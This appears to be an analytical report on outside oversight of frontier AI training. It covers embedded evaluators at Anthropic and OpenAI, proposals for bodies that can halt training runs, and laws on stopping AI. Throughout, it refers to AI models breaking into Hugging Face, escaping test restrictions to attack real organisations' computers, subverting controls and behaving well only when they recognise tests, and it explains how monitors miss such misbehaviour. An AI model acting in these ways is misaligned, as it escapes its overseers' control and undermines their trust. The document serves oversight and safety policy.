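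Outside testers had usually received only the final checkpoint, shortly before a model's public release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. Apollo pointed out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An outsider with access only to the model cannot check these controls.

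### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, which lets it limit how much of the confidential evidence the public sees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

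Anthropic wants evaluators who are expert in how tests of AI models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the expertise requirement better than Anthropic's other main partner meets the independence requirement.

That partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Its AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, assess their alignment and carry out red-teaming. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, to build capacity for this work. Constantin describes this as Anthropic paying the firm that will evaluate it, and adds that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The people doing the evaluations could easily come to depend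 on $200 million a year, even though Accenture as a whole is big enough not to. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, and says it would prefer pooled or government money.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are particularly useful during training, because a change in score between checkpoints is hard to interpret if the test has also changed.

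### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It said they would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These could include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, some staff |
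| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains? | Model internals |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |

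Goodfire's role differs most from a monitoring committee's. It will study the model's internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

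Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests. They can also request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

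Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A trial sponsor also chooses its committee's members, so this approval alone does not make Transluce less independent than a typical committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the programme's protocols. Such periods usually require people to wait between working for an evaluator and working for the company it evaluates.

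If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach that committee directly. A similar route would have helped the VIGOR board when its request for an analysis of heart attacks went to Merck. However, the Safety and Security Committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

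Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo has complained more strongly. It had planned for six people to spend four months examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their controls, whether demanding tests could provoke such behaviour, whether it had occurred during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on 4 December, reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

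This restriction could make reassuring results nearly useless. If Apollo found that one stage of training did not reward subversion, an earlier or later stage might still have rewarded it. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, think Apollo may not be able to reach a definitive answer. A monitoring committee for a trial at 50 hospitals would have the same difficulty if the sponsor let it see the results from only one.

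### Looking for what the monitors missed

METR's assignment at OpenAI is the closest of these to an interim review. According to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI selected the run and must agree to the access and safety arrangements. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and can follow up a suspicious result with further searches and experiments.

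METR will have records of the model's attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and will know which ones OpenAI's monitors flagged, so it can estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors missed. Suppose a run produced 10 million rollouts, the monitors flagged 500, and all 500 showed real misbehaviour. METR draws 10,000 of the unflagged rollouts at random, examines them closely and finds three more cases. At that rate, the unflagged rollouts would contain about 3,000 cases, and the monitors would have caught only about one case in seven.

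Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 8,800. Even if METR found no cases in its sample, the run could still contain up to about 3,000. But an evaluator who saw only the 500 flagged rollouts could not make such an estimate and would have to trust that the monitors worked.

METR can also load saved checkpoints of the model and give them new tasks. By giving the same tasks to checkpoints from different weeks, it can see roughly when a bad tendency first appeared, which OpenAI would need to know to choose a safe checkpoint to return to. The earlier checkpoint also serves as a rough substitute for the missing control group. However, the comparison cannot show which part of the training caused the change, and a later checkpoint might behave well only because it has become better at recognising tests. METR can partly check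 for that using the rollouts from training, since the model produced them while doing its usual tasks.

The timing may be less favourable, because a run that OpenAI describes as its largest "to date" might already have finished. METR's findings would then come too late to change that run and could only improve the next one. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment in which METR would test the monitors directly.

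### Publishing a conclusion without most of the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The estimate was a judgement and has no known margin of error. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved agreed on the estimate. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

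Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was trying to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still freely state its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

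Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing but cannot check METR's reasoning. The finding is easy to overstate. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. Other researchers would need the evidence to judge whether the acceleration extends to work that is harder to score.

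Still, METR found something nobody could have learned from Anthropic's public documents. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic described its central estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that its overall acceleration exceeded two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

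METR also agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR's work influenced that disclosure.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had no power to stop anything, but it found that a staff survey supporting the argument was too small and too vaguely worded to prove much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. But the model had been on sale for about three months by then, so the review improved the argument for Anthropic's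 earlier decision to release it.

The terms for publishing have improved this year, at least formally. When METR (2026) reported in June on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Under the November agreements, as Apollo Research describes them, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work. The right is worth having because, if a company withholds a great deal, the public will at least hear that it did.

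### What employees may tell an evaluator

Documents do not record everything that matters. An outside evaluator's fastest way to learn about the poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident would probably have been to talk to the two employees who had warned executives about it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how such conversations work in Apollo's pilot. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before the discussion becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked.

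Apollo also cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

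A fair reason for this rule is that an offhand remark may be wrong or out of date. The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, because an employee with a serious worry has to raise it in a way that lets OpenAI find out. The company had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from those dismissals that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions for the assessors unacceptable.

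OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if they have that access, assessors may still know little about what worries the people who build the models.

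### Dependence on access

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too closely tied to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

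Members of trial committees often have ties to sponsors too, but a university cardiologist who annoys one sponsor can keep treating patients. METR's main work is evaluating models from a few companies, and it cannot do that work well if they stop giving it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's need for strong working relationships with companies affected the design of that project, in which it offered participants a "silent exit" option.

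Taking no money therefore solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator can still hesitate to write something that might lose it access the next year. Transluce expects to follow its six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but has not yet settled the terms with OpenAI, so it will be negotiating for more access around the time it reports the pilot's findings.

Retaliating would also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic publicly promised permanent access, and ending METR's access after a critical report would look like an attempt to hide something. This protects METR more against being openly cut off than against a company answering requests more slowly or granting a little less each time.

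### Secrecy and the closed session

Anthropic keeps some information confidential because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training methods. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR already assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name (METR, 2026).

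These are good reasons to make evaluators use company laptops and to check text before it leaves the building. They are weaker reasons to limit what a vetted evaluator sees inside, although companies restrict their own employees' access too. The redactions in METR's acceleration study are hard to judge because only Anthropic and METR know the reason for each one. If the missing evidence explained how to automate AI research, publishing it could make everyone less safe, but hiding it also protected Anthropic's lead shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

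A monitoring committee also keeps secrets, and during a trial it tells the public far less than METR did, but its secrecy excludes different people.

| | Committee's closed session | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the interim results | The committee and its statistician | The developer, and evaluators as far as it allows |
| Whom confidentiality excludes | The sponsor, investigators and public | Mainly competitors and the public |
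| What it protects | The validity of the trial | Security and the developer's commercial position |
| Request for more data | Goes to the statistician, ideally without the sponsor knowing | Goes to the developer, which can refuse |
| Evidence after the review | Regulators can ask for it when the trial ends | The developer can request redactions |

A trial's sponsor cannot see how the groups compare, so it learns something new from a committee's recommendation. Anthropic and OpenAI can already see nearly everything they show an evaluator. The evaluator may notice something they overlooked, as METR did with the staff survey, but much of its influence comes from the prospect that others will read its findings. Redaction therefore weakens an embedded evaluator more than confidentiality weakens a committee.

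A developer could not be kept from seeing interim results as a trial sponsor is, because its engineers need them to run the training. But it could let evaluators keep some test questions and scores private, so that nobody could train the model to pass them. Transluce can bring some of its own tests, but it will run them on OpenAI's infrastructure, so it would need an assurance that OpenAI will not inspect them.

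Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so at least someone other than the staff responsible for training can read them unredacted. A trial committee's records, by contrast, can go to a regulator that does not answer to the sponsor.

None of the evaluators has said it can stop a training run. A data monitoring committee cannot stop a trial either, but regulators and ethics boards back its advice. An evaluator who found a dangerous trend at OpenAI could warn the company and appeal to its board committee. If the trend were in a model OpenAI used only internally, Transluce's agreement would bar it from publishing the result.

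## Proposals for an outside body that can halt a training run

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes giving a US regulator the power to pause a training run, which embedded evaluators lack. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop certain actions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every mental task. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards for developers.

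| | US regulator | Supervisor under contract | Government AGI project | Shared thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt | A certification board | A supervisor the company cannot dismiss | Any staff member at first, then the board; also the president | Unspecified |
| Trigger | Abilities outrun the forecast | An unresolved concern about a listed action | Suspected extreme risk, or too few votes to continue | A model reaches an agreed level |
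| Evidence | Test scores at checkpoints | Left to the contract | A safety case before work continues | Proof of adequate safeguards, by a test still to be written |
| Way to resume | New forecasts hold up, or the developer shows the abilities are safe | Fast appeal, or a published override | The board accepts a safety case | Unspecified |

### Pausing a run that outpaces its forecast

*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, with some elements of drug approval. Any training run planned to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations would need authorisation from a new federal agency. For each large project, the agency would appoint a board of its own officials and independent machine learning experts.

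In its application, the developer would predict the model's test scores at a series of checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction. Such forecasts are possible because the loss falls fairly predictably as computation increases, although particular abilities can still appear suddenly. The agency would check the developer's reasoning before the run and set safety and security requirements to match the predicted abilities.

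Suppose a developer predicts that its model will score 40% on a hacking test halfway through training, with a range of 35 to 45%, and the model scores 52%. The developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts ended at a much higher level, the agency would tighten the requirements. The board could pause the run if, given those forecasts, it would probably have refused to authorise the run. It could also pause the run in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training.

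This proposal is the closest of them to a trial's stopping boundary. The developer states the expected values before the run, an outsider approves them, and both compare them with interim results. The forecast also partly makes up for the lack of a control group. But the comparison only detects departures from the forecast, so the agency would have to catch any danger the forecast already implies before authorising the run.

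Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high would bring costly safeguards and forecasting too low would risk a pause. They could still reduce the risk of a pause by asking for wide ranges, which *Certified Safe* allows for unusually novel models, so the board would need to examine the width of each range as carefully as the forecast itself.

Some results would fall outside the ranges by chance. If a developer ran 20 tests at each of 10 checkpoints, and each range had a 95% chance of containing the result, about 10 of the 200 results would fall outside. Since the first consequence is only a revised forecast, most of these false alarms would create some work but would not delay training.

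The developer would run the checkpoint tests itself, so it could cheat. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. The agency would inspect sites during training, and afterwards it could repeat a secret sample of the developer's experiments.

The computing threshold is another weak point because, as methods improve, dangerous models could fall below any fixed level. *Certified Safe* ranks this among the most serious problems for the whole scheme. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it.

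### A supervisor with a short list of stops

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages and ask companies to take on only the first now. In that stage, a company would publish who can stop its work, who can override them, and how long it takes to build and to check each new model. The later stages would bring in contracts and then laws. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

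Under the contract, a supervisory team paid from a pooled fund would work inside each company. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop a training run would not report to the chief executive.

Under the published list, the supervisor could stop three actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Read literally, the list does not cover runs that have already begun, so a supervisor who saw a dangerous trend in the fifth week could halt the run only if the contract treated each checkpoint as a new start. Adding "continuing a run past a checkpoint" to the list would fix this.

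Rosenbacke and colleagues leave it to the contract to define what evidence a stop requires and how long it may last. But they want a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal. Each override would go on the public record with a name and a reason. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to intervene, at least in its own files, and those decisions would be reviewed.

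The independent body they outline would have five to seven members, who would read companies' published answers, judge whether they were adequate, and update those judgements every six months. They compare it to a Swedish council that gives opinions on draft laws but cannot block them. It would not be suited to deciding within days whether to extend an emergency stop, which would require technical staff, access to the evidence, and authority that the outline does not give it.

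The funding rules are more precise and would bar any contributor from supplying more than 20% of the body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. This limit would protect the body from one company's objections better than Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would protect an evaluator. The body could still be vulnerable if several companies objected to the same decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a stopping rule based on unfinished checks. Before a run, the company would state which reviews and incident investigations it had to complete before the next major step. If training took four months and a proper review took six, the company would have to wait or publicly override its own rule. The rule would not require anyone to quantify danger, but the company could weaken it by defining a "complete" review too narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually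 have the independent body write that definition.

### A board that must vote to continue

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but considers how such a project could stop safely. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could halt a run through a designated colleague. That colleague would avoid contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

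The staff member would then send a justification to the project's internal compliance and risk teams within about an hour. If they found the threat credible, the justification would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would have the final say on resuming. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same designated colleague, because the data centres would have no outside connection.

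Giving everyone the power to halt a run makes sabotage easier. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead request a pause, which the internal teams would quickly review. That would prevent some needless halts but might be too slow if a model were already escaping. Immediate halts seem the better choice, because the requirement for senior approval after the first hour limits the damage from a bad decision.

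The board would also vote at planned checkpoints: before pretraining, after pretraining, before staff use the model, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the project could continue only if a supermajority accepted it. If a seven-member board required five votes, three members could stop the project. A vote as close as the one in the propranolol trial would therefore stop the project, whichever side had the majority.

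Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The board could stop the work if evidence of safety were missing, without having to prove danger. Congress would have to give the board this authority by law. Otherwise the board could only advise a government that had started the project partly to beat its rivals.

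### Perplexity as a shared measure

In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI had already called for frontier developers to agree on common safety principles. The November proposal is more specific. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes its two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. OpenAI wants the companies to agree on these limits among themselves, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

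They would need a common way to measure progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For each word or word fragment in a test text, the software records the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

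log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct continuation is about 37% at 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and 50% at 0.69.

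Perplexity has practical advantages as a boundary. It is essentially the loss that developers already track during pretraining, so they could check it at every checkpoint without weeks of expert testing. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure for pacing AI. Mowshowitz would use it as one measure among several.

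To compare models fairly, companies would have to test them on the same text, and none of the models could have been trained on it. The published figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation dataset. An outside body would need to keep a test text secret and check the results. Otherwise, a company near the limit could choose text that made its model look weaker.

The larger problem is that perplexity mostly reflects pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its perplexity, and reinforcement learning can add abilities without improving text prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad index of abilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%.

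If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that this would hold, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into other methods. A perplexity cap would also have given little warning before OpenAI's pauses in August and September, which concerned reinforcement learning and models escaping their restrictions.

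OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, and wants the first safety check to examine how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* points out that the company has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass, and calls for an agreement that names who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if companies agree on numerical limits before their models reach them, but they could easily move "evolving" limits whenever a model came close.

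### What existing laws can stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation could resume.

The provisions Perez describes mainly cover AI in use. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, and Korean law provides for an emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services". Neither clearly gives an outside body the power to interrupt the training of an unreleased model.

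No US federal law gives anyone the power to stop AI systems. An executive order published in June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models, but its section on them does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval for developing them. State AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", including of training, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

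Officials can still intervene through other laws. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from two Claude models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards.

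The episode is a poor model for halting a training run, although the government moved quickly. The order restricted access to finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training. The government never published the order or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear legal process based on technical facts. Without published criteria, neither the company nor the public could tell what evidence would justify imposing or lifting a stop.

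The safety commitments that Not For Private Gain cites give state attorneys general some leverage over OpenAI. They could presumably go to court if they thought the company had broken those commitments. But the commitments bind only OpenAI, and a lawsuit would be slow compared with a training run.

In the EU, the main dispute is about when in a model's development the AI Act starts to apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped.

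Other parts of the Act support a broader reading. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations' computers, though the companies had not intended to test them there. Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks arising from development. A company could reply that this duty begins only when it puts a model on the market, and so does not cover a model it uses only for research.

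Even if the Act applies, it contains no explicit power to halt training. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission might argue that pausing a run counts as reducing a risk, but a developer would have strong grounds to challenge that interpretation if it had not yet released the model.

Perez would give authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on. Authorities could use such a power to halt a training run, which cannot continue without its data centre. Perez also wants authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence.

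An outside body would need the technical ability to stop a training run as well as the legal authority. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In cases where an autonomous agent could have been stopped, what was missing was mostly the technical ability to do it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September even though the company had the right to stop its own run.

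### Expertise, secrecy and capture

An outside body would need people who understand training runs, and most of them work for AI companies, used to, or might want to. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that this dependence on the industry cannot be eliminated. They propose fixed terms, declarations of interest, technical advice from outside the company, and a waiting period before a supervisor may join the company. Medicine has a much larger pool of experts in universities and hospitals.

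Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that examining a model's abilities requires specialists, who are scarce, and that the conclusions go out of date quickly. Reviews of a company's decision-making need less technical expertise and stay useful for longer. An outside body could therefore start by checking whether a company had followed its own stopping rules, though it would still need specialists to judge whether those rules were good.

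Hiring qualified people might not solve the problem. *Certified Safe* rates the lack of complete safety requirements and reliable tests as a serious difficulty, and the supply of talent as an uncertain one. Members of a trial board can disagree about a z-score while trusting the calculation, but a board overseeing a training run might first have to argue about whether the test measured the right thing.

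Companies also object that outsiders could leak valuable secrets or make theft easier. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers mark proprietary information and that the agency's staff follow strict security rules. Gomez and colleagues suggest different levels of access and secure rooms where auditors can examine sensitive material. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the supervisor the evidence but publish only a summary, and would require a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld.

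Secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing the evidence than against letting an outside body halt a training run, since trial committees already review confidential data in closed sessions. Appeals would be harder, because the people reviewing the decision would need the same evidence and the same security clearance as those who made it.

A regulator can also become too close to the companies it oversees. *Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by noting that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people killed in two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that Boeing obtained an exemption from the FAA and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

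Rosenbacke and colleagues use the 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer check its own work. They also cite Credit Suisse, whose Swiss regulator had broad powers and raised concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Their rule that supervisors must record decisions not to act is a sensible response, because there is otherwise no evidence that a supervisor chose not to use a power.

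### Liability and rivals

A mistaken stop could cost a company a lot of money, and a mistaken decision to continue could harm people who had no part in it. Perez says that legislators must decide who is responsible when a stop fails, comes too late or is unjustified. Supervisors would hesitate to stop a run if they were personally liable only for needless stops, and would be tempted to stop any run they were unsure about if they were liable only for harm.

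Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by the evidence available at the time and by whether the decision-maker answered warnings in writing. They compare a badly designed penalty to a surgeon's incentive to refuse the sickest patients to keep death rates low. They concede that their approach would not remove this problem, and that a complex failure may not be any one person's fault.

Competition is harder to deal with. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the contractual stops take effect only after a set number of companies have signed. This would protect the first to sign, but if the contract required five signatures and only four companies agreed, the supervisor would have no power over any of them. A company facing an expensive stop could also withdraw or move its work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers would refuse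 to deal with companies that left, but they accept that lasting control would need a law.

A US law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. *Certified Safe* rates the possible loss of America's lead as one of the most serious objections to its scheme, and recommends research into reducing the regulatory burden. A single government project would remove competition between domestic companies, so Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it could apply one set of pause thresholds more reliably. The project would still face foreign rivals, and concentrating the work might alarm them.

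Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project prepare for diplomacy from the start and develop ways to verify an international agreement, possibly through controls built into AI chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other's inspectors onto missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have more trouble finding a training run spread across ordinary data centres or deciding whether a checkpoint had crossed a threshold. Until governments can verify such things, a short pause is much easier than an open-ended one to justify to people who fear foreign competition.

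## A stopping boundary applied to a training run: a worked example

A board with the power to halt a training run would need a rule for when to halt it. Engineers already write rules that automatically stop runs that are failing to learn, and one from 2026 works much like a clinical trial's stopping boundary. A rule for dangerous behaviour is harder to write, and a hypothetical run with simple numbers helps show why.

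### An automatic rule for a failing run

In *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack*, Tran and Dang (2026) used new software to train a language model with 124 million weights, tiny by current standards. They wanted to match an earlier published model. Every 250 steps (a step is one update of the weights), they measured the held-out loss, the model's prediction error on text kept out of its training data. For comparison, they had already trained the same model with established software on the same machine for the first 2,000 of the planned 18,865 steps.

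A separate program read the measurements every few minutes. If the loss was more than 5% above the reference at three checks in a row, the program would end the run and leave a marker to stop other software from restarting it. Tran and Dang required three checks because a single measurement can be noisy. This added little delay, because the third check came only 500 steps after the first.

The 5% margin was wide enough that ordinary variation between runs would almost never trigger the rule. When Tran and Dang repeated the reference run on different hardware, the loss at step 2,000 changed by only 0.09%.

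They had no measured reference curve after step 2,000, so they estimated the rest of it. If the loss rose above the estimate, the program could only issue a warning, because an error in the estimate might otherwise stop a healthy run. The program could still stop a run whose loss was no longer improving, since that check needs only the run's own loss.

The program never triggered a stop. In a later run, which adapted another model to medical questions, it made 146 checks without raising an alert. That suggests the rule causes few false alarms, but it is no evidence that the rule would catch a real failure.

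Loss is well suited to a rule like this. Tran and Dang averaged each measurement over about ten million words and word fragments, so chance barely affected it. They also knew from the earlier run what a good value was. A developer has good reason to stop a run with a high loss, because it is wasting money.

Dangerous behaviour has none of these advantages. Serious incidents are rare, so chance strongly affects the count. Nobody has a reference curve for how often a healthy new model should try to get around its restrictions. Stopping can also mean giving up a model with a very low loss.

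### An invented run with five checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints during reinforcement learning and tests each one on the same 2,000 tasks. In each task the model works on a computer with restrictions. Testers count the tasks in which it takes an unauthorised action, such as using a password that nobody gave it. Before the run, the developer and an outside committee agree to tolerate a rate of 0.5%, or 10 incidents per checkpoint on average. All these numbers are invented.

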